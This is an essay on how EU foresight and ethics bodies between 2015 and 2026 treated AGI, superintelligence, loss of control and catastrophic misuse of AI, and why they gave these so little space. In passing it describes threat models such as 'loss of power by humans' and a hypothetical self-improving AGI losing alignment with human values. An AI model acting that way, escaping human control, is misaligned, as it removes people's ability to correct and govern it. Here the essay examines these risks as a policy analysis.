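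| 2020 | 75, plus four clusters | Deepfakes, text-to-image synthesis, a cluster on neural networks |
| 2021 | 93 | AI ethics, health chatbots, AI that uses less energy |
| 2024 | 221 | Large language models, explainable AI, trustworthy AI |

None of the four lists includes AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The 2019 edition does mention misuse. In their entry on generative adversarial networks, which can produce realistic images, music and prose, Eulaerts and colleagues note concerns about malicious use, such as fake photographs and videos. They also include the "internet of battlefield things", which combines robots with sensors in soldiers' armour, radios and weapons. They describe how it could help troops understand their situation and assess risks, but not how it might harm people on the opposing side. Neither entry describes misuse on a catastrophic scale.

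The entry on AI ethics in the 2021 edition is broader. Eulaerts and colleagues expect AI and robotics to "bring major disruptions in our Society", because supply chains and other essential systems increasingly depend on them. They say this raises ethical questions but do not specify any.

The method had some successes. The 2020 edition picked out text-to-image synthesis a year before image generators became popular with the public in 2022, although the authors expected them to use generative adversarial networks and the popular systems mostly used a different technique. Eulaerts and colleagues also counted the kinds of journals in which neural networks had recently begun to appear, and concluded that they were spreading through all fields of science and technology. This is weak evidence of generality, since a hospital's network for reading scans and a bank's network for detecting fraud may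 share only their basic design.

The search was less helpful with language models. When the JRC ran it in early 2022, it detected numerous signals related to neural networks, but Eulaerts and colleagues left them all out of the report, along with the signals related to COVID-19, and did not explain why. ChatGPT came out in November of that year. Large language models then appeared in the 2024 edition with an activeness of 99%, which Eulaerts and colleagues attribute to recent advances and the launch of commercial products. By then language models were hardly a weak signal, since the team was already using a version of GPT-4 to write its signal descriptions.

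The 2024 edition puts 25 topics in its cluster on AI and machine learning. Many are about protecting privacy, for example by training a model on data that never leaves people's phones, or about explaining a model's decisions. "Trustworthy AI" is perhaps the closest to work on loss of control, but the term more often refers to fairness, transparency and reliability. Eulaerts and colleagues write that American and European researchers specialise in this area and in "human-centric AI", and they interpret this as a concern for ethics. Their figures support the claim of specialisation only for the United States. A score above 1 means that a region publishes more on a topic than its share of all science would suggest. The United States scored 2.00 for trustworthy AI and 2.25 for human-centric AI, while the EU scored 0.49 and 0.78.

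The Joint Research Centre's *Weak signals in Science and Technologies 2019*, published in 2020 as a follow-up to the centre's first list, flags two kinds of risk. One is technological dependency, which arises when Europeans do little of the research or own few of the patents, and which the report identifies in 98 of the 256 topics. The other is that one or two organisations may hold most of Europe's knowledge of a subject. The report lists neural networks among the areas where Europe is vulnerable. By these criteria, an AI system that could help design a pathogen would count as a risk to Europe if Americans or Chinese owned the patents, but not because of the harm the pathogen could do.

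### What a search of papers can miss

The pandemic shows the basic limitation of searching published papers for early signals. The 2020 edition contains 106 signals related to the new coronavirus, drawn from more than 35,000 publications, but Eulaerts and colleagues found them after the virus had spread around the world. The 2019 edition, which searched papers up to 2018, has entries on vaccines for Ebola and Zika and on viruses that infect pigs, tomatoes and grapevines, but it could not have included a virus that nobody had yet identified. Governments most need warning of dangers like this, which become visible in journals only after they have begun to do harm.

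The minimum of five publications cannot explain why superintelligence is missing, because people had been writing about it for decades and had published many more than five works on it by 2019. The term's long history may have kept it out by lowering its activeness score. Older papers enlarge the denominator, so the score can be low even if the danger is growing. Much of the discussion also took place in books, blogs and preprints (papers posted online before journal review), whereas the JRC searched a database made up mostly of peer-reviewed journals. Companies also do not have to publish their most advanced work.

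A more basic problem is that the search is designed to find technologies, while many dangers come from a combination of technologies with people's motives. A journal may publish one paper on a language model, another on laboratory robots and a third on making viruses more infectious. The software would put each in a different set and would not assess what a terrorist could do with all three. Its indicators also don't measure how bad the consequences might be.

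Eulaerts and colleagues planned to follow the search with a Delphi survey and workshops, in which experts would review the results and consider the effects on Europe's economy and society. The experts could have added dangers at that stage, but they would have started from a list of technologies that did not include AGI.

### Scenarios of government after 2030

Scenario writers do not need a published literature, so they can cover what a literature search leaves out. *The Future of Government 2030+* (Vesnic-Alujevic, Stoermer and colleagues, 2019) explored how power might shift between citizens, companies and governments. The JRC carried out the project for the Commission's digital department, according to the EU Policy Lab (2023), the JRC's foresight and design team.

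More than 150 citizens took part, with representatives of civil society, think tanks, business and the public sector. The organisers held workshops with citizens in six EU countries, and separate ones in Brussels with civil society organisations and think tanks. According to the Joint Research Centre's *A Citizen Centric Perspective on New Government Models*, the workshops produced 20 stories, which the team turned into four scenarios. About 100 design students then used the scenarios to develop 40 concepts, and the JRC made a game to help others debate them.

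The P2P Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Perspective on New Government Models for Europe after 2030* reproduces the JRC's short definitions of the scenarios. With some detail from the project's workshop material, they are roughly as follows:

- **DIY Democracy:** Inequality grows, governments can no longer provide proper public services, and communities organise themselves.
- **Private Algocracy:** Giant digital companies hold power over citizens and governments.
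- **Super Collaborative Government:** Citizens, governments and others make policy together.
- **Over-Regulatocracy:** Government stays in charge but, as the name suggests, regulates too much.

AI could be useful in all four scenarios. Communities might use it to run services the state had abandoned, and a collaborative government might use it to sort thousands of citizens' proposals. An over-regulating government could use it to check that everyone followed the rules. But in Private Algocracy, control of the technology determines who governs.

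"Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. It could arise if people relied on a few platforms for work, shopping and news, until the companies running them knew more about their users than any ministry did. Algorithms would decide which information, prices and job offers each person saw. Governments might then depend on the same companies for their data and computing, which would make the companies difficult to regulate and almost impossible to replace. A company could then settle questions that parliaments used to decide, and voters would have no way to dismiss it.

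The scenario does not require AGI, since the narrow systems that companies already had in 2019 to rank, recommend and predict would be enough. Nor does it involve loss of control, because the algorithms do what their owners want. It is closer to catastrophic misuse, because a company that oppressed people and that nobody could remove would amount to a lasting tyranny. The JRC's definition covers the companies' power over governments but not oppression or permanence, so it falls short of that threshold. It still describes a concentration of power through algorithms more directly than the EPSC's 2018 warning of "power asymmetries".

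The project's central question may have kept the scenarios from going further. The question was how citizens, together with others, would shape government, policy and democracy in 2030 and beyond, which presupposes that citizens will still have some influence. A participant could have suggested a future in which machines made the important decisions and nobody could overrule them, but it would have fitted the question poorly. Reducing 20 stories to four scenarios would also tend to favour ideas that several groups shared over an unusual idea that came up only once.

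### Megatrends and the first Strategic Foresight Reports

The JRC's Megatrends Hub, a website for policymakers, covers 14 large developments, including climate change, urbanisation, migration and the changing nature of work. The closest heading to AI is "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity", but none mentions AI itself. That is unsurprising, since megatrends are based on long records of data.

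The European Commission began publishing annual Strategic Foresight Reports in September 2020, a few months into the pandemic, to build foresight into all areas of policy, according to EU Reporter. The first report was about resilience and proposed prototype "dashboards" to help governments monitor how well their countries could withstand shocks. A dashboard can show hospital capacity or dependence on imported minerals, but it is less suited to a technology that does not exist yet, because there is nothing to count.

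The 2021 report was about Europe's capacity to act independently, and the 2022 report was about how the green and digital transitions could support each other. The JRC contributed a study to each. None of the three reports had advanced AI as its theme, though in 2021 the Commission listed AI among the technologies in which Europe should strengthen its capacity. This continued the concern with competitiveness in its 2018 strategy.

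### "Loss of power by humans"

*Risks on the Horizon* (Joint Research Centre, 2024) identified 40 future risks and used a Delphi survey of experts to assess their scope and severity. The results suggested that three might be existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". This was a considerable change from the weak-signal reports, in which the worst consequence of AI named was fake pictures and videos.

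The study used a different kind of horizon scanning. According to a Joint Research Centre article (2024), staff combined signals of change from their regular scanning exercises into "snapshots" of possible futures, from which they derived the risks. Combining the signals probably made the difference, because it let staff consider what would happen if several developments occurred together and reason well beyond the published evidence. Software that ranks topics by the age of their papers cannot do this.

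"Loss of power by humans" seems to mean that power passes to something that is not human, since some humans would still have power if a dictator or a company seized control of everything. AI is the obvious candidate. Like the clause on superintelligence in the 2019 ESPAS report, the phrase could mean that people willingly hand over their decisions or that they lose control of the machines. The abstract does not specify which, and it does not mention AI in connection with this risk.

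The study clearly names a danger close to loss of control and treats it as among the worst that humanity could face. But the experts judged its scope and severity, which measure how much harm an event would do, not how likely it is or when it might occur. An asteroid that could destroy civilisation would get the highest severity score however unlikely or distant the collision. A severity rating is a good reason to assess a danger, but on the scale used here it does not count as an assessment by itself.

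Wilkinson had warned that Delphi surveys can lose outliers as the experts converge, but an unusual idea survived in this one. Opinion had also changed. The survey appeared about 18 months after ChatGPT, and in the previous year many leading AI researchers had signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. ESPAS first wrote of AI "taking over" in the same year as the JRC study. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from a better method and how much from the subject having become respectable.

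The JRC's EU Policy Lab (2024) described the study that September and again listed the loss of human power among the existential threats. It presented the work as a way of bringing foresight into traditional risk assessment, which usually deals with hazards that have happened before, such as floods and earthquakes.

### The 2025 Strategic Foresight Report

The Commission published no Strategic Foresight Report in 2024, a year of European elections (Damen, 2025, *Strategic Foresight Report 2025*). By the time it published the next one, Commission President von der Leyen was speaking openly about human-level AI. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that when governments negotiated the current budget, people expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that they now expected it in 2026. In 2019 Servoz, writing for her predecessor, had set general AI aside as too speculative.

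The European Commission's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, published in September 2025, looks ahead to 2040 and beyond. It introduces the idea of "resilience 2.0" in response to the severe disruption of the global order since 2020. According to CADE's *The EU's 2025 Strategic Foresight Report*, the Commission describes frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) as advancing faster than any previous technology. The Commission expects these systems to transform manufacturing, healthcare and energy, and to create new security challenges. It also treats Europe's reliance on a few foreign cloud computing providers as a strategic risk, much as the JRC treated foreign patents in 2020.

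This is a stronger statement about the speed of AI than any in the Commission's 2018 strategy. The reference to "security challenges" is less informative, because it could mean anything from more convincing fraud to biological weapons, and a government would prepare for these in very different ways.

The report does point to a policy, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Creatives Unite's *2025 Strategic Foresight Report* (2025), a news item from a platform for the cultural sector, says the Commission wants AI to align with European values and presents the code as a strategic approach. The code is a set of voluntary commitments that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks developers of the most capable models to examine four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyber-attacks,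 and harmful manipulation. The EU's regulatory work had become more specific about these dangers than its foresight had.

The Commission regarded the 2025 report as transitional. Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to be proactive and anticipate crises* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to analyse major trends every year from 2026. In June 2026 the EU Policy Lab (2026) published four new scenarios about threats to European democracy. It warned that, without careful design and continuous human oversight, AI could lead to biased decisions, automated voting and weaker accountability. These dangers are more specific than those in the definition of Private Algocracy. Automated voting could also be a step towards the loss of human power that the JRC had called existential two years earlier.

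## Why advanced AI received so little space

No single explanation fits every document. Reliance on economic sources and concern with competitiveness explain the most. Servoz and the JRC's readiness researchers also gave their own reasons for setting AGI aside. The 2030 horizon, ESPAS's worry about frightening its readers, and drafting by several institutions explain less.

Each explanation implies a prediction that readers can check. In the table, "documented" means someone involved put the explanation in writing, and "inferred" means it fits the texts but nobody involved has confirmed it.

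| Explanation | What it predicts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon: AGI lay beyond 2030 | Authors who look further ahead say more about AGI | The horizons are documented, their effect on AI is inferred |
| Doctrine: frightening news paralyses people | Authors omit extreme dangers or offer a remedy with them | Documented for ESPAS in 2019, but its application to AI is inferred |
| Drafting: institutions removed contested claims | Independent authors say more than committees | Inferred for ESPAS, documented for a Commission expert group |
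| Sources and agenda: authors saw AI as an economic subject | Jobs and competition dominate, even where authors know of larger dangers | The sources and aims are documented, the crowding out is inferred |
| Judgement: AGI was remote or a distraction | Authors give a reason for leaving it out | Documented for Servoz and the JRC's readiness study, inferred elsewhere |

### The 2030 horizon

Expert surveys give the horizon explanation some support. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061, that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter test than AGI as defined here, because it includes physical work and requires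 machines to beat people rather than match them, so the same researchers would presumably have expected AGI sooner.

Other surveys gave broadly similar dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median estimate was a 50% chance that machines would match people in most professions by about 2040 to 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years later. A short version of the paper came out in 2014, early enough for ESPAS's 2015 report to draw on. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported that researchers surveyed in late 2019 gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

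An author whose report stopped at 2030 could therefore say that most experts expected AGI later, but the surveys did not rule out an earlier date. If the probability in the 2016 survey rose evenly between 2025 and 2061, it would have been about 15% by 2030. The median respondent also gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Multiplying the two gives a risk of slightly under 1% that AGI would arrive by 2030 and lead to such an outcome. This estimate is crude because it combines a mean with a median and assumes that an early arrival would be no more dangerous than a late one. Still, ESPAS's 2015 report had room for wild cards, and AGI would have fitted among them.

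The surveys were also weak evidence. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but when Grace and colleagues asked some of them about automating every occupation, which is logically almost the same question, the figure rose to 122 years. On the first question, researchers who had studied in Asia expected it to take 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected 74. Foresight authors had good reason to distrust such dates, but anyone who distrusts them has less reason to be sure that AGI will come after 2030.

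The papers did not apply the 2030 horizon consistently. In 2019 Gaub described what would happen if temperatures kept rising after 2030, and Servoz made claims about jobs "in the longer term". The JRC's scenarios of government were explicitly about 2030 and beyond, yet they left AGI out. ESPAS's 2024 report, which looked ahead to 2040, said more about extreme outcomes, as we would expect if a shorter horizon had limited the earlier papers. But ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, so the longer horizon may not have been the reason.

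Catastrophic misuse of AI doesn't require AGI, so the time horizon is an even weaker excuse for leaving it out. In February 2018, a month before the EPSC's note, a group of experts published a report on how criminals, terrorists and rogue states might misuse AI over the next five years. Two of them, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, later drew on the report when advising the Commission's experts in *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

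### Catastrophic news and paralysis

Gaub opens the 2019 ESPAS report by arguing against alarming readers. She writes that studies of the future have been pessimistic for 70 years, that people pay more attention to negative statements, and that pessimism does not make a forecast more accurate. She also argues that the more catastrophic the news, the less likely people are to act, because the change required of them is so large. She calls this the "Cassandra Curse" and says that pictures of dying cancer patients have not stopped people from smoking. She believes good foresight "promotes action", and she promises to write in a spirit of "constructive optimism".

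Someone who holds this view might well leave superintelligence out or mention it only briefly, but the view did not rule out discussing frightening, extreme outcomes. In the same report, Gaub writes that warming beyond 1.5 degrees could at worst mean "the extinction of humankind altogether".

The report might have discussed problems only where readers could do something about them. Europe had a target of 32% renewable energy by 2030 but no comparable plan for superintelligence. This version of the explanation is more plausible, but it also fits the report badly. Gaub mentioned superintelligence in her scenario of inaction and offered no remedy. By her own standard, she should have either left it out or said what to do about it.

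She writes that people act mainly when they can imagine what a development would mean for them. That is also a reason to explain more, because a single clause about superintelligence gives them very little to imagine. Some measures were also available, such as more research on reducing AI's risks. In the 2016 survey, 48% of researchers wanted society to give this research a higher priority than it had, and only 12% wanted a lower one.

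Climate change may have received more space because it had far more data behind it and because Gaub calls it the most pressing policy issue of the day. But the data do not support her claim about extinction, for which she gives no source, so she was not holding climate change to a stricter standard of evidence. She was probably more used to hearing climate change described as a danger to humanity.

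The doctrine appears in only one report, so it cannot explain why the JRC and the EPSC gave advanced AI so little space. The JRC's work made no such argument, and the EPSC's note mentioned human survival in its opening lines.

### Drafting by several institutions

The consultation on the 2019 report involved Parliament's research service, the Commission, the Council's secretariat, the EU's diplomatic service, two advisory committees, the European Investment Bank and outside experts. With so many readers, a sentence that one institution disliked could easily have been cut or made vaguer. The unclear wording about superintelligence could have resulted from this process, or from one author writing in a hurry.

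No participant seems to have said publicly that ESPAS removed a passage on advanced AI. Réchard describes the network as a "free space" for discussing the long term. That is an insider's view, but the published text gives it some support, since Gaub bluntly tells European governments that their political systems are not making the changes the climate requires. The disclaimer also meant that no institution had to defend the report.

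Stronger evidence against this explanation is that neither Servoz nor the JRC's scientists gave AGI much more space than ESPAS did. Servoz was solely responsible for his study, and the JRC's scientists did not have to agree their charts with the Council or the European Investment Bank.

### How an expert group cut back its warning about AGI

A related case provides much better evidence for the drafting explanation. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. The group published a draft that December.

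The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) included a subsection on longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself without supervision. A footnote explained that such an AGI might build a more powerful successor, which might build another. Even if the original designers had carefully given it human values, those values might not survive each step, and the system "might lose alignment with human values". The experts thought that the probability might be very low from the standpoint of 2018, but that the harm could be very high, and they recommended spending money to reduce the uncertainty.

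AGI therefore received an explanation, a rough assessment and the highest degree of treatment, "acted on". No ESPAS, EPSC or JRC publication discussed here went that far before 2023. But the subsection began with a warning that it had been "highly controversial" and that the members had not agreed on it.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) reports that the group received more than 500 comments before presenting its final version on 8 April 2019. That version kept a short paragraph on long-term concerns and recommended assessing them regularly. It moved AGI and superintelligence to a footnote, which says that some members considered them examples of such concerns while many others thought this unrealistic. It also dropped the explanation of how an AGI might lose its values. The remaining recommendation gives readers little idea of what they should be assessing.

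There are two main accounts of the change. Klöver and Fanta emphasise pressure from industry in *No red lines*, an article based on interviews with members. Of the 52 members, they count 26 representatives of companies and business associations and four specialists in ethics. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told them that he and a colleague had been asked to define "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that industry members then had the term removed. He made the same complaint in slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, calling the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger 2019).

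But Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the passage on long-term risks stayed. Dignum is the computer scientist who had attended the EPSC's hearing on AI, so at least one expert there may have opposed raising the subject. Klöver and Fanta don't quote either academic on this point, and they exaggerate when they claim that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely".

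The other account comes from Nathalie Smuha, the Commission official who coordinated the group (Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). Although she had reason to defend the process, she writes that no subject caused as much discussion as AGI and artificial moral agents, and that the members were still debating them in the last hour of the last meeting. Most members accepted that long-term risks mattered but disagreed about whether AGI was one. They often did not divide by interest group on this question, which is consistent with the report that academics led the opposition.

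The group worked by consensus, which gave determined objectors on either side a great deal of power. If some members will not sign a text that treats AGI as a danger, and others will not sign one that ignores it, they can usually agree only to record their disagreement, as the final footnote does.

Researchers who had wanted more were disappointed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician who writes about extreme risks from AI, had worked with Metzinger on some passages that the group did not adopt (Häggström 2019). Metzinger called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best document of its kind in the world (Metzinger, in *Ethics washing made in Europe*). In another part of the article, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". This is too harsh, because the guidelines recommend assessing those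 risks regularly, but they did lose the explanation.

Smuha responds to the charge of industry control by arguing that the consensus rule stopped any one interest group from imposing its views. Every member could also have published a dissent, and none did. This reasonably explains why no group could force words into the text, but it does not answer Metzinger's complaint about red lines, because a rule that requires everyone's agreement also makes it easy to get words taken out.

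The case shows that group drafting can weaken a warning about AGI, but not that this happened at ESPAS. Gaub's report came out in the same month as the final guidelines and gave superintelligence about as little space, though it had one lead author and no known consensus rule. Something other than group drafting must have kept its discussion of superintelligence brief.

### Economic sources and the race with the United States and China

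ESPAS learned about AI largely from consultancies, technology companies and studies of automation, so it naturally wrote about jobs, investment and market share.

The EPSC's note is the best test of this explanation because it begins with Hawking's warning and then advises Europe on how to compete. Neither ignorance nor the 2030 horizon can explain that shift. The same is true of the Commission's strategy of April 2018.

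At the time, many people saw AI in terms of competition. *Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2019), a report for the Brussels think tank CEPS, described world leaders as rushing to secure an advantage and Europe as struggling to keep up with the United States and China.

Other material was available within the EU institutions. In October 2017 the European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, held a workshop on whether it was rational to be optimistic about AI (STOA 2017). The psychologist Steven Pinker opened it with a lecture on how human life has been improving. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, then argued that AI would never have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity. Häggström, Metzinger and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, gave other views. In March 2018 the European Parliamentary Research Service published essays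 by Bentley and these three speakers in *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018).

The same research service took part in the consultation on ESPAS's 2019 report. Gaub or her reviewers could have summarised the disagreement in a paragraph without taking sides. She probably didn't leave it out for lack of sources, since she had cited a book that discusses superintelligence.

The economic agenda left room for catastrophes. In 2015 ESPAS described a deadly pandemic and a famine after nuclear war, neither of which has much to do with competitiveness. The agenda therefore explains the lack of space for advanced AI only in a narrower sense, that the writers were willing to cover disasters but did not think of AI as belonging with them. This is an inference from what they wrote and cited, since none of them has said so.

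### The case for leaving AGI out

AGI may not have seemed worth the space, and good researchers of the period would have agreed. Renda, also a member of the Commission's expert group, wrote in February 2019 that all existing AI was narrow and that nothing in its development pointed to AGI in the immediate future. He said the experts he had consulted confirmed this. He wanted Europe to handle AI "with care, not with fear", and complained that noise about robots taking over had tainted the debate.

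Floridi had gone further in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that worrying about them distracted people from the problems existing technology was already causing. This is the best argument for leaving advanced AI out. A report for a busy commissioner has room for only a few subjects, and biased software and intrusive surveillance were harming people in 2019. If AGI was a century away, a page about it would have taken space from those problems for very little benefit.

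The argument depends on the estimate of a century. Philip Boucher, who worked in Parliament's scientific foresight unit, proposed a sensible rule for such disputes in March 2019, writing that every kind of AI is worth discussing but that arguments should rest on specific methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities (Boucher (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence matters*). His example of an extreme danger was self-replicating robots "centuries from now", which he called speculative and unlikely. AGI is a less exotic prospect, and survey respondents gave even odds of something more demanding within about 45 years. Under Boucher's rule, a sceptic who rejects those surveys should provide a different estimate.

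Servoz's reason was that general AI was too speculative, while the JRC's readiness researchers thought that nobody could properly evaluate it. They did not give a probability or a date. Neither the 2015 nor the 2019 ESPAS report gives such reasons, and a writer who had concluded that superintelligence was too remote to matter would be unlikely to put it in a scenario for 2030.

Even some specialists in extreme risks did not press the EU to discuss AGI. In their advice to the expert group, Avin and Belfield praised the draft as an important step and concentrated on malicious use. They recommended that teams of security experts attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, that developers assess the risks of sensitive research before publishing it, and that governments consider monitoring the hardware, data and talent that AI requires. They also advised against stories of a "robot apocalypse".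 Their advice suggests how a foresight report could take catastrophe seriously without settling the argument about AGI. ESPAS and the EPSC could have examined how terrorists or governments might misuse the AI of the next five years, and which of these measures would make that harder.
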